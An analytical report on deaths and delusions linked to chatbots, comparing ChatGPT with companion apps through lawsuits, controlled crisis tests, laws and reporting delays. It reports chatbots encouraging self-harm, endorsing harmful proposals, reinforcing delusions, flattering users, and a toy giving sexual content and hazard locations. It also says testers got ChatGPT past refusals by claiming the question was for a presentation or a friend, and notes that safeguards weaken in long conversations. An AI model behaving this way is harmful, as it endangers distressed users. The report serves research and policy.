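The publicised cases are an uneven sample. Chung and colleagues searched Google News for general terms such as "AI companion", but the only products they searched for by name were ChatGPT and Character.AI, and they screened only the first 100 results of each search. They could find a death linked to Gemini or Chai only through a general term, so some of ChatGPT's dominance may come from the search itself. Only ChatGPT, Character.AI, Meta AI and Replika appear by name in their results, while Maheux and colleagues found young people using 88 products.

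News coverage follows lawsuits. Of the 45 articles for which Chung and colleagues recorded whether legal action was mentioned, 42 referred to a lawsuit. The earliest article in their sample appeared three weeks after the Raines sued OpenAI. A case is much less likely to enter the sample if the family has no lawyer.

Lawyers have good reason to prefer rich defendants. An injury suit takes years and needs expert witnesses, and winning one against a tiny developer with no money may pay nothing. OpenAI can afford to pay damages, and so can Google, which Garcia sued together with Character.AI. Nobody seems to have measured how much this preference affects which chatbot deaths reach court. But it probably hides harm on the smallest apps more than harm on Character.AI, which families sued before they sued OpenAI.

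The number of known cases also depends on whether conversations are saved. Chung and colleagues recorded the main type of evidence for 61 articles. It was chat logs or screenshots in 34 of them, and police or medical records in only one. Relatives may never learn that a chatbot was involved if they can't unlock a phone or, like Peralta's parents, haven't heard of the app on it. Apps that don't keep old conversations, or whose users delete them, will produce fewer known cases, however dangerous the apps are.

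OpenAI adds to the imbalance by publishing its estimates. Reporters can cite its figure of more than a million suicidal users a week, but they have no such figure for companies that publish nothing, and readers could easily assume those companies' chatbots are safe.

Most of these biases inflate ChatGPT's share of known harm relative to little-known apps. But the composition claim is about change over time, and the biases have changed too. Reporters and lawyers were following companion apps in 2023 and 2024, and many turned to ChatGPT from August 2025. A rise in ChatGPT's share after that date might reflect new harm, or only more people looking for it. None of this supports the departure claim, which concerns only flagships.

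The comparison of rates has a different bias, because people who are already unhappy may choose companion apps, which would make those apps look dangerous even if they caused no harm. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that followed Chinese adolescents over time. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence didn't predict worse mental health. Across the research the paper reviews, poor mental health was associated with using AI for emotional or social needs, but generally not with using it to learn. Character.AI's higher rate per user could therefore be partly due to its users already having poorer mental health.

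### Giving every chatbot the same crisis

Controlled tests remove that problem by sending the same messages to every product. *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 of the most visited chatbots, 15 companions and 10 general assistants. It excluded pornographic products and those built for mental health. One researcher played a teenager in three situations adapted from medical training cases: suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and substance use. Two paediatricians rated the 75 resulting conversations without being told which chatbot was in each.

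| Result | General assistants (30 conversations) | Companions (45 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinically appropriate | 83.3% | 22.2% |
| Empathetic | 93.3% | 42.2% |
| Recognised that the teenager needed more help | 90.0% | 40.0% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific resource | 73.3% | 11.1% |

The companions did worse even on empathy, which they are supposed to offer. All ten general assistants had a published policy on self-harm content, compared with seven of the 15 companions.

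The statistical tests treat the 75 conversations as independent, but each chatbot supplied three, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the reported significance suggests. The raters may also have guessed which transcripts came from companions, since a chatbot playing a character is easy to spot. Neither problem seems large enough to explain a 61-percentage-point gap in appropriate replies. Liao and colleagues also found a gap in the same direction, using invented users and longer conversations.

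*The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* offers limited evidence for the comparison because it tested no general assistants and only two companions, too few to represent the companion market. Simulated teenagers put six harmful proposals to ten bots. The two companions endorsed 58% of the proposals on average, and the eight bots in the role of therapist endorsed 25%. All ten reacted to explicit talk of suicide, but three supported a depressed girl's wish to join her AI friends "in eternity".

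The main weakness of these tests is that they resemble the conversations ChatGPT handles best. Brewster and colleagues used standard prompts, whereas Raine and Brooks talked to ChatGPT for weeks or months. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a review by Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026), found that most studies test chatbots with a single message written by a researcher. Chatbots did worse when the user hinted at suicide or disclosed the risk gradually, as teenagers often do.

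Results also depend on how hard the tester pushes. When the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as a 13-year-old struggling with self-harm, ChatGPT gave harmful content 44% of the time, according to Zuromski and colleagues. If it refused, the testers said the question was for a presentation or a friend, and it often then answered. This result is much worse than the general assistants' average in Brewster and colleagues' study, where the scripted teenager didn't try to get round refusals.

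A good score also doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Zuromski and colleagues cite interviews with adults who had turned to chatbots in a crisis. None reported calling a crisis line after the chatbot suggested one, and some found the suggestion distressing. Zuromski and colleagues found no research that followed young users over time to see whether chatbots changed their risk of suicide.

The tests make it likely that companion apps are riskier per conversation, at least in short ones, but ChatGPT could still give more inadequate replies in total because it has far more users. Companions gave replies that fell short of appropriate 4.7 times as often as general assistants (77.8% against 16.7%). If ChatGPT performs like the average general assistant, Character.AI performs like the average companion, and the same share of each product's daily users raises a crisis, ChatGPT would give about 12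 times as many of these replies, since it has 55 times as many daily users. Character.AI's users would have to raise crises about 12 times as often for the totals to be equal.

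## Can assistants and companion apps be told apart?

Harm can migrate from assistants to companion apps only if the two are different kinds of product, and comparing ChatGPT with Character.AI depends on the same assumption. The distinction could depend on what a company sells the product for, how engineers design it, or what people do with it. OpenAI sells ChatGPT mostly as an assistant, but its design and some of its use look much more like a companion app's.

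### Sold as an assistant

OpenAI sells ChatGPT mainly as help with writing, learning and work, but has also promoted it for companionship. *AB 1988* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on chatbots and users in crisis, notes that Altman has likened ChatGPT to the sentient AI in the film *Her*. He also announced that it could "act like a friend" and generate "erotica for verified adults". The committee concluded that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Gemini "can also be companion chatbots".

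A chatbot's stated purpose is also a poor guide to how relationships with it start. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) studied r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum with more than 27,000 members for people in relationships with chatbots. In 10.2% of posts, the relationship had grown unintentionally out of practical use, while in 6.5% the user had deliberately looked for a companion. The paper concludes that AI companionship "rarely begins intentionally", which overstates this result, because most posts apparently didn't make the origin clear and about two in five of those that did described a deliberate search. Still, the other three in five described people who became attached to a chatbot they had started using as a tool.

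### Memory, voice, warmth and personality

A language model doesn't remember earlier conversations by itself. ChatGPT's memory feature saves details from them and adds these to the model's input in later chats. To the user, it seems like talking again to someone who remembers their earlier conversations.

Custom instructions work similarly. The user describes once how ChatGPT should behave, and the software adds that description to every new conversation. A companion app also gives its model a description of a character, usually written by the company or another user. Companion developers may also train their models for the role, as Chai did, so the products aren't identical. But a determined user can make ChatGPT behave much like a companion by writing a page of text.

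The forum's members shared detailed advice on how to do this. One planned a document listing the companion's mood, health, sleep, hunger and recent reading. The chatbot would generate a random number for each before a chat, so that its personality varied from day to day. Another advised asking the chatbot to describe its own style, saving the answer as its "voice DNA", and pasting it into the custom instructions whenever the personality drifted. Others told the chatbot when a reply was too sterile and praised the ones they liked.

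OpenAI noticed early that speech could strengthen attachment. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis of a child-safety bill, quotes OpenAI's report on GPT-4o, in which the company warned that a human-like voice might lead people to trust the model too much. Some early testers used language suggesting a bond with it, such as "This is our last day together." OpenAI thought these remarks seemed harmless but wanted to study longer use. If such language appeared even in testing, people who talked to the model daily for months were likely to go further.

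Warmth gives users a reason to confide in the chatbot, and memory lets it refer back to what they said. Both features also have ordinary uses, so a company can't simply remove them. In *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* (O'Leary, 2026), OpenAI's head of global policy argues that memory lets students continue long projects and helps ChatGPT recognise worrying patterns. A campaigner from the children's advocacy group Fairplay told The Journal that leaving long-term memory unrestricted by default in teenagers' accounts was "a major gap in safety". Both have a point, because a system needs a record of earlier chats to detect that someone is getting worse, and the same record makes the chatbot feel like a confidant.

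OpenAI has separated some companion-like behaviour from the rest of ChatGPT. In August 2026 it launched ChatGPT for Teens, which blocks romantic and sexual chats and stops the chatbot from implying that it is conscious or has feelings for the user. Allison Mishkin, OpenAI's head of child development, told Global News that the company had looked for cues that might make a teenager "kind of develop a relationship" with the model. Torney and Radesky point out in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that this is a mode that starts when the user is known or suspected to be a teenager, not a separate app. A 19-year-old and a 17-year-old can therefore use the same product and get noticeably different amounts of companionship from it. Any design-based distinction between assistants and companion apps would have to consider a product's settings as well as the product itself.

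### How many people use ChatGPT as a companion?

The best evidence that companionship is a minor use of ChatGPT is OpenAI's September 2025 study, *How People Use ChatGPT*. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sorted more than a million conversations by topic and found that nearly 80% were for practical guidance, seeking information or writing. According to a summary from United Nations University, only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% concerned games or role-play. The summary treats the idea that AI is becoming "our therapist and companion" as a myth.

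Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT* gives the study's totals as more than 700 million weekly users and 18 billion messages a week. The two personal categories make up only 2.3% of messages, but that is about 414 million a week and could involve many people. The published shares don't show the number of people, which depends on how many of these messages each person sends.

| Messages on these topics per person per week (assumed) | People |
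|---|---|
| 10 | 41 million |
| 26, the average for all ChatGPT use | 16 million |
| 100 | 4.1 million |
| 500 | 0.8 million |

Character.AI has about 20 million monthly users in total, so even the lower estimates would make ChatGPT one of the largest companion services. OpenAI's estimate that 1.2 million people a week show signs of heightened attachment is near the bottom of the range.

The 2.3% could be too high or too low as a measure of companionship. It includes people asking how to apologise to a sister, which isn't companionship. But sorting by topic hides some companionship, because a woman who asks the chatbot she calls her husband what to cook for dinner would be counted under practical guidance. When OpenAI sorted the same usage by what users were trying to do, it put 11% under "expressing", which usually means personal reflection, exploration or play. That is almost five times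 the combined share for the two topics. The study also left out users who said they were under 18, though several of the best-known cases involve minors.

An earlier analysis of a million ChatGPT logs, which Pataranutaporn and colleagues cite, found that sexual role-play was the second most common use. In OpenAI's sample of ordinary accounts, however, all games and role-play made up only 0.4% of use. The most likely explanation is that the logs came from very different groups of users. OpenAI's sample is the better guide to typical use, though the company had a commercial interest in the result.

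The Reddit study starts instead with people who have companions and identifies which products they use. Pataranutaporn and colleagues collected the forum's 1,506 top-ranked posts from December 2024 to August 2025 and used a language model to label them. The partner's platform was ChatGPT or another OpenAI product in 36.7% of posts, Character.AI in 2.6%, and Replika in 1.6%.

These figures show that people form romantic attachments to a flagship assistant, but they don't show that most AI relationships happen on ChatGPT. Replika's users have their own forum, so many of them have less reason to post in this one. ChatGPT leads Character.AI by about 14 to 1 in the posts but by at least 41 to 1 in monthly users, so even in this forum Character.AI appears about three times as often as its number of users would predict.

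The labels are also rough. When the researchers repeated the task with another company's model, the two models' labels agreed only moderately, with an average correlation of 0.516 on single-answer questions. Posts in companion forums aren't always about the writer's own companion. In *Me and My Bot*, Fabes (2026) used language models to label 5,504 posts from eight such communities and found that only 45% concerned the user's own relationship with a bot, even though his search terms favoured relationships.

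More posts in the MIT study described a clear net benefit (25.4%) than net harm (3.0%), while 9.5% acknowledged emotional dependency and 1.7% mentioned suicidal thoughts. The true balance may be worse, because popular posts in a supportive forum probably over-represent happy relationships, and someone whose relationship ended in a crisis may never have posted. The percentages combine all platforms, so they can't show whether a companion on ChatGPT is safer than one on Replika.

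The blurred boundary also affects surveys of teenagers. *AB 1988* cites a report by Minnesota's attorney general that says roughly half of teenagers use companion chatbots, 24% at least weekly and 11% daily. In Pew's survey, only 9% of American teenagers said they had ever used Character.AI, one of the best-known companion apps. The surveys asked different questions, but if more teenagers use companions daily than have ever tried Character.AI, many almost certainly use other products, probably including general assistants, as in the study by Maheux and colleagues.

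According to a more reassuring figure from O'Leary, nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity in a given week. More than one in ten could still be using it for company, because the same teenager can ask about both algebra and loneliness. Adam Raine used it for both, according to his parents' complaint.

### A teddy bear running on GPT-4o

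Some products are harder to classify as assistants or companion apps because one company sells the chatbot and another supplies the model. A developer can pay to use OpenAI's models through the API, then add its own instructions, voice and packaging.

In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, reported on tests of AI toys. One toy, a teddy bear called Kumma from the small company FoloToy, ran on GPT-4o by default. In long conversations it discussed sexual topics in detail, and it told the testers where to find dangerous objects in a home. OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking its rules. FoloToy withdrew the bear and put it back on sale about a week later. The testers were adults, so the report shows what Kumma could say to a child but doesn't show that it had harmed one.

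Kumma supports the claim that risk has moved to smaller developers if we attribute the harm to FoloToy, which sold the product, but not if we attribute it to OpenAI, which supplied the model. Most people treat Sydney as Microsoft's failure even though Bing ran partly on OpenAI's models, and by the same convention Kumma was FoloToy's failure.

The convention makes sense for legal duties, because the seller decides who gets the product. OpenAI doesn't allow children under 13 to use ChatGPT, while FoloToy put the same model into a teddy bear. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) likewise places its duties on whoever makes a companion chatbot platform available to users. Its exemption for voice-controlled devices doesn't apply to a device that sustains a relationship or is likely to elicit emotional responses, so the law would probably cover a toy that acts as a child's friend.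 The US Senate's GUARD Act, a bill on chatbots and children, originally applied to anyone who "owns, operates, or otherwise makes available" a chatbot to individuals in the country, but an amended version also focuses on providers, covering only those who make one publicly available to end consumers.

Companies that supply a component of a product may also be responsible for damages. Judge Conway let Garcia pursue Google as the maker of a component of Character.AI, and a family harmed by a toy could try the same argument against OpenAI. OpenAI's ability to cut FoloToy off also shows that OpenAI had some control.

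The source of the fault matters more for measuring safety. Testers could send the same messages to the plain model and to the toy. If both gave bad answers, that would point to a weakness in the model, which other products might share. Bad answers only from the toy would point to FoloToy's instructions or missing filters. If testers recorded only the seller's name, a fault in one popular model could look like many unrelated failures by small companies.

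### Is ChatGPT a companion in law?

Legislators have had to draw the boundary in words, and they have drawn it in different places.

| Law or bill | Status | Main test | Does it cover ChatGPT? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Signed October 2025 | Can the chatbot meet a user's social needs? | Almost certainly |
| New York's companion law | In force since 5 November 2025 | Is it designed to simulate a relationship in three specified ways? | Uncertain |
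| GUARD Act, as introduced | October 2025, since replaced | Is it designed to encourage or facilitate simulated friendship, therapy or emotional interaction? | Arguable |
| GUARD Act, as amended | Reported to the full Senate in May 2026 | Does it behave like a companion? | Probably |

California's SB 243 defines a companion chatbot by its capabilities, as an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and is "capable of meeting a user’s social needs", including by showing human-like features and sustaining a relationship across several interactions. ChatGPT fits each part of this definition. The law exempts bots used "only" for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance, so a chatbot that people also use for company isn't exempt. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims agrees that, for chatbots outside the exemptions, purpose doesn't determine whether the law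 applies.

OpenAI's conduct supports this reading. The April 2026 version of SB 1119, a later bill named after Adam Raine, reused SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot. When the Legislature passed SB 1119 that August, O'Leary welcomed it as a standard for ChatGPT and noted that lawmakers had tried to preserve "responsible uses of ChatGPT’s memory feature". OpenAI wouldn't have needed to discuss its memory feature if it thought the bill covered only its competitors.

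New York's test, in *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700*, is narrower. It covers systems "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship" by doing all three of these things: remembering earlier sessions to personalise the conversation, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and sustaining a dialogue about personal matters. ChatGPT plainly remembers earlier sessions and can sustain a personal dialogue. It is less clear that it asks questions about emotions that go beyond answering the user, or that OpenAI designed it to simulate a relationship.

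The law also exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency improvements or for research or technical assistance. OpenAI could cite its usage study to claim that exemption, but the study also found that about 70% of consumer use is unrelated to work, and Altman's comparison with *Her* wouldn't help. A law firm writing on Mondaq interprets the law as covering chatbots that merely act as companions, which is hard to reconcile with the word "designed". Opponents of *AB 1988* seem to read New York's law more narrowly. A California broadband trade group objected that the bill's definition, taken from SB 243, was too broad, and asked for New York's definition instead.

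The U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025) first defined companion chatbots by their design, then was amended to define them by their behaviour. The digital-rights group EFF warned that the bill's definitions were broad enough to include general-purpose models like ChatGPT. As introduced, though, the bill covered only chatbots "designed to encourage or facilitate" simulated companionship or emotional interaction, so OpenAI could have argued that it didn't design ChatGPT for that purpose. The amended text instead covers chatbots that simulate a sustained relationship or emotional interaction, whether by showing persistent affection, engaging in "interactions involving emotional disclosures from the user", or maintaining a persona that claims to be a sentient being, fictional character or social entity. ChatGPT engages in interactions of the second kind whenever someone confides in it and it answers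 with sympathy.

The distinction would matter a lot because the bill bans minors from using AI companions. OpenAI could say that ChatGPT for Teens isn't a companion, since it blocks romance and claims to have feelings. But OpenAI can't stop teenagers from sharing their emotions, and refusing to respond could be dangerous. A court would have to decide when a sympathetic reply becomes a simulated emotional interaction.

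The Federal Trade Commission grouped assistant and companion companies together in September 2025, when it opened an inquiry into the risks to children who use chatbots as companions (Fortune, 2025). It sent orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, of which only Character Technologies is mainly a companion company. The attorneys general who wrote to the industry that December also mixed the two, addressing Chai, Nomi and Replika alongside Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Neither list is a finding that the products are equally dangerous.

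### Company, product or use

The same case can support or weaken the migration thesis depending on how an observer classifies it.

| Case | Company | Product | What the person used it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sewell Setzer III | Character.AI | Companion app | Romantic role-play |
| Thongbue Wongbandue | Meta | Companion character | Romantic conversation |
| Adam Raine | OpenAI | Flagship assistant | Schoolwork, later confiding distress |
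| Allan Brooks | OpenAI | Flagship assistant | A question about pi, later a shared mission |
| Kumma tests | FoloToy, with OpenAI's model | Toy | Simulated play |

Classifying chatbots by company puts Wongbandue and Setzer in different categories, although both had romantic conversations with artificial characters. Classifying by product separates Raine from Setzer, although both allegedly confided suicidal thoughts to a chatbot that seemed to understand them. It also groups Raine's last conversations with other people's recipe searches.

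How people use a chatbot is therefore a better guide to the danger than who sells it, but use is harder to measure. A researcher can look up the seller, but usually needs the conversation to establish how someone used the chatbot, and the use may change halfway through. "Companionship" is also too narrow a category, because it doesn't fit Brooks, who was trying to solve a problem. Useful categories would include confiding distress and testing an unusual belief, as well as romance and friendship.

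If the migration thesis is defined by kind of use rather than by product, much of it becomes the claim that serious harm is concentrated in long, personal conversations, which take place on both companion apps and flagship assistants. That claim could be true even if no harm ever moved between products. The displacement claim still has to be about products, because companies tighten rules product by product and users respond by staying or leaving. Someone who takes an AI partner from ChatGPT to Replika changes products but not the kind of use, so a test of displacement would have to record both.

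## Why did these harms surface slowly, and had they ever left ChatGPT?

If serious harm clusters in long, personal conversations, outsiders will often learn of it late. A year without reported deaths linked to a flagship assistant might mean nobody died, or only that families hadn't yet found the chats. The disclosure lag, the time between a harm and its first public report, helps tell these possibilities apart.

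### Days for an embarrassment, months for a death

| Event | Product | Release or death | First widely reported | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay's abuse | Microsoft's research chatbot | 23 March 2016 | Within a day | Under 16 hours |
| Sydney's outbursts | Bing | February 2023 | February 2023 | Days |
| Flattering update | ChatGPT | 24 April 2025 | By 27 April 2025 | Up to 3 days |
| Setzer's death | Character.AI | February 2024 | October 2024 | About 8 months |
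| Raine's death | ChatGPT | 11 April 2025 | 26 August 2025 | 137 days |
| Gavalas's death | Gemini | 2 October 2025 | 4 March 2026 | 153 days |

The kind of harm predicts these lags better than the kind of product does. On ChatGPT, flattery that users posted online surfaced within three days, while Raine's death took 137 days. If ChatGPT's fame made every harm on it quick to surface, his death should have become public much sooner. Companion-app deaths took from a few weeks, for the Belgian man, to 22 months, for Peralta, and both flagship deaths fall within that range. However, the comparison rests on a handful of events and includes no public embarrassment on a companion app.

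The lags haven't obviously shortened. After August 2025, parents and lawyers had a well-known example of what to look for, yet Habib's parents sued 175 days after he died.

Counting from the death also understates the delay. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1192* (2025), Raine's conversations about suicide allegedly began in January 2025, roughly seven months before the public heard of them. The complaint against Google concerns the seven weeks before Gavalas died, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Google Gemini Chatbot Urged Florida Man to End His Life*, so the suit came about 200 days after that period began.

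The description of the newer harms as "less viral" than Tay's needs qualification. News of the April update spread across social media in a weekend, and the Raines' suit drew worldwide coverage, from the New York Times to the BBC. The AI Incident Database attaches fewer than ten reports to Raine's case and 27 to a security robot that rolled over a child in a mall, but these counts are a poor measure of attention because, as *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) explains, one prolific contributor often submits many of the reports on a single incident. The delay in Raine's case came before publication, after which it spread as fast as Sydney's.

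### Why the evidence arrives late

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six steps between a harm and a database entry. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise the AI's part in it, keep a record, and get that record to a person who will report it. The report then has to be picked up by a database and judged to be within scope. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an embarrassing screenshot has a 95% chance of passing each step and a private crisis has a 50% chance. About 74% of the screenshots would reach the database, but only 1.6% of the crises.

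The early steps are hardest for private crises, especially when the person affected has died and can't report the harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) points out that developers may be unable to detect some diffuse harms, which then come to light only if the people affected report them.

OpenAI held the conversations, but it had decided not to refer self-harm cases to the police. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), it attributed this decision to "the uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions". It also said that human reviewers looked at conversations in which users planned to hurt others and could refer those cases to the police. The decision on self-harm is defensible, since many people would stop confiding if they expected a visit from an officer, but it mostly left relatives to discover these cases.

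Relatives may not see a clear warning either, because the conversations change gradually. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 reported incidents involving children, warns that slow harms such as dependency rarely produce a single event to report. These harms also reach one user at a time. In April 2025, thousands of people could compare screenshots of the same flattery on the same weekend, but a family that finds one disturbing log can't tell whether the chatbot treats other users the same way.

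Families often find the chat logs only after a death. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who had confided suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT, died in early 2025. The public learned of the chats about six months later from an essay by her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1190*. Reiley could publish her own account, but most families rely on a lawsuit, and the filing date depends on lawyers. Lacey, Shamblin, Ceccanti and Enneking died between June and August 2025, but their families all sued on 6 November, so the public learned of the four deaths together.

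### What a test of one reply misses

In a post published the day the Raines sued, OpenAI admitted that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions", because parts of the model's safety training may weaken as the conversation grows. ChatGPT might suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, then, many messages later, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI said it had learned this "over time" but gave no date. Microsoft had reported a related problem with Bing in February 2023.

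A test that scores one reply to one message can miss this completely. The example below uses invented failure rates for a conversation with 200 replies.

| Chance that a reply is harmful | Failures in 1,000 tests of a first reply | Chance of at least one harmful reply in 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% throughout | 1 | 18% |
| 0.1% for the first 50 replies, then 1% | 1 | 79% |

Both models get the same excellent score on first replies. Even at a constant failure rate, a model has many more chances to fail in a long conversation, and the second model also gets worse later in the conversation, which the test doesn't cover. The calculation treats replies as independent. In real logs, one delusional reply makes the next more likely, so failures would probably cluster in fewer conversations and last longer.

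A single message can also be hard to interpret on its own. OpenAI noted in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) that an ordinary request may mean something very different after earlier signs of distress. The Instagram post that Habib allegedly scheduled on the night he died is an example. The earlier signs may be in another chat, so OpenAI introduced "safety summaries", short notes that carry relevant warnings into later conversations for a limited time.

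OpenAI reported that these updates improved safe responses by 50% in its tests of long conversations about suicide and self-harm. If that means a relative rise in the share of safe replies, the earlier share was at most two thirds. Yet The Decoder reported that in October 2025 OpenAI had described the updated GPT-5 as more than 95% reliable in longer conversations. Both figures could be accurate, because OpenAI designed the later test around especially difficult cases. A claim of reliability therefore depends heavily on which conversations a company chooses to test. OpenAI still calls gradual risk a "difficult, long-term challenge".

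### How delay can look like decline

Incident databases collect public reports of harm, so they inherit every delay in reporting. Suppose a chatbot contributes to ten deaths in every quarter of its first year. Two of each ten become public in the same quarter, three in the next, three in the one after that and the last two in the fourth. A researcher who counts the known deaths at the end of the year would find this:

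| Count | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual deaths | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Known deaths, by date of death | 10 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Known deaths, by date of first report | 2 | 5 | 8 | 10 |

The actual number of deaths never changed, but the chatbot seems to have become 80% safer if the known deaths are sorted by date of death, and deaths seem to have increased fivefold if they are sorted by date of report.

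Real databases mix the two methods. The AI Incident Database dates Raine's case to his death in April 2025 but Rottenberg's to her mother's essay that August, although Rottenberg died before Raine. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that automatically gathers incidents from the news. Its entry on Raine's case, OECD's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Allegedly Contributes to Teen's Suicide* (2025), is dated 27 August. An entry from October 2025, OECD's *AI Chatbot Conversations Linked to Teen Suicide in the US* (2025), seems to include Setzer's death, more than 19 months after it happened.

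Better rules would help only partly. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) explain in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that some harms have no clear beginning or end, and that one system can repeat the same failure with many people. Editors then have to decide whether to record one incident or thousands. The AI Incident Database includes OpenAI's estimate that more than a million users a week show signs of suicidal planning in a single entry, *Chatbot users experiencing suicidal ideation*, and Raine's death is also one entry.

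Mengesha and colleagues tried to count cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. In the AI Incident Database they found two for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Of those 12, only six were about individuals; three described safety tests and three were general accounts, including the one based on OpenAI's estimate. The OECD's monitor had 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025, partly because it may count articles published more than four days apart as separate events. After the researchers removed duplicates and general stories, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

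Changes in media attention distort these trends further. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, told Time that the rise in recorded incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes an opposite effect, in which individual incidents get less coverage as AI becomes routine. If newspapers stop reporting each new chatbot death, the recorded count could fall even if people keep dying at the same rate.

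These problems would have misled anyone who checked in July 2025 whether the harms had left ChatGPT. Rottenberg, Raine, Lacey and Shamblin had all died by the end of that month, but none of their conversations with ChatGPT was yet public knowledge.

### Returned, persisted or grew?

Three histories could explain why ChatGPT cases began to appear in 2025. Harm may have returned when design changes made a fairly safe chatbot worse. It may have persisted unnoticed from the start. Or it may have been rare until large numbers of people began to confide in ChatGPT. Each history implies something different about the period before OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024.

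| History | Harmful replies when different models get the same conversation | Distressed people confiding before May 2024 | Harm that old records would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned | Rarer with early models than with GPT-4o | Many | Little |
| Persisted | About equally common | Many | Much |
| Grew with confiding | About equally common | Few | Little |

Documented cases from before GPT-4o are scarce. None of the deaths publicly linked to ChatGPT appears to have happened that early. Kat's husband and four patients in the Tennessee hospital study may be earlier cases of delusion, but neither source firmly establishes what ChatGPT wrote. The AI Incident Database links one complaint to GPT-4 and Shamblin's death to GPT-4 Turbo, both older models, but both events happened in 2025. Shamblin's lawyers name GPT-4o, so the database's GPT-4 Turbo label may be wrong.

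This silence is some evidence against persistence. More than two years have passed since GPT-4o's release, longer than even Peralta's 22-month lag, so some earlier deaths should have surfaced by now. However, few relatives in 2023 would have thought to look through a chatbot's history. California also generally gives families two years to sue over a wrongful death, so it is mostly too late to file the lawsuits that usually make such deaths public.

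There is some evidence that the harms returned after design changes. Accounts from Carrier's mother and Jacquez, and ChatGPT's reply to Gordon in early 2024, suggest that the chatbot was once more reserved. In the DelusionEval replay tests, GPT-4 Turbo endorsed delusions less often than GPT-4o did, but it also discouraged self-harm less often. The self-harm result depends on only a few people's conversations, but it suggests that the older model wasn't reliably safer for someone in crisis. Harms involving delusions and those involving suicidal crises may therefore have different histories.

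The number of people confiding in chatbots has almost certainly grown. Mengesha and colleagues cite figures of 140 million weekly ChatGPT users in January 2024 and 300 million a year later, and a survey in which 32% of American adults had used chatbots for health information by December 2025, twice the share in 2024. From such sources they estimate that Americans had about 4 million chatbot conversations about suicide or self-harm in 2024, with bad responses in 2.4 million, and 12 million in 2025, with bad responses in 4 million. The failure rate would have fallen from 60% to 33% while the number of conversations with bad responses rose by two thirds.

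Those estimates can't show which of the three histories is correct, because the researchers had to assume part of the answer. OpenAI has published no comparable figures for models before GPT-4o, so Mengesha and colleagues applied a 60% failure rate to the whole period from January 2024 to July 2025. They also assumed that the same 0.15% of weekly users discussed suicide throughout. The estimates would therefore miss any change in the model or in users' habits before August 2025. The 60% rate comes from conversations that OpenAI chose for their difficulty, so the real totals are probably much lower.

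Most likely, more people brought their troubles to ChatGPT while its design got worse. GPT-4o made ChatGPT more likely to reinforce delusions and romantic attachment, though its weakness with suicidal users may predate that model. If these harms had left ChatGPT and later returned, the claim that they had left would have been roughly right until 2024 and wrong afterwards. If they had persisted throughout, the claim was never right. If they simply grew as more people confided in ChatGPT, there had been little serious harm there to leave.

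OpenAI could test this by drawing a random sample of stored conversations from 2023 and early 2024, scoring them with its current detection system, and publishing the monthly shares of distressed users and harmful replies. Outside researchers could send the same long conversations to every older model still available. They would need to start some conversations from scratch instead of replaying logs written mostly by GPT-4o.
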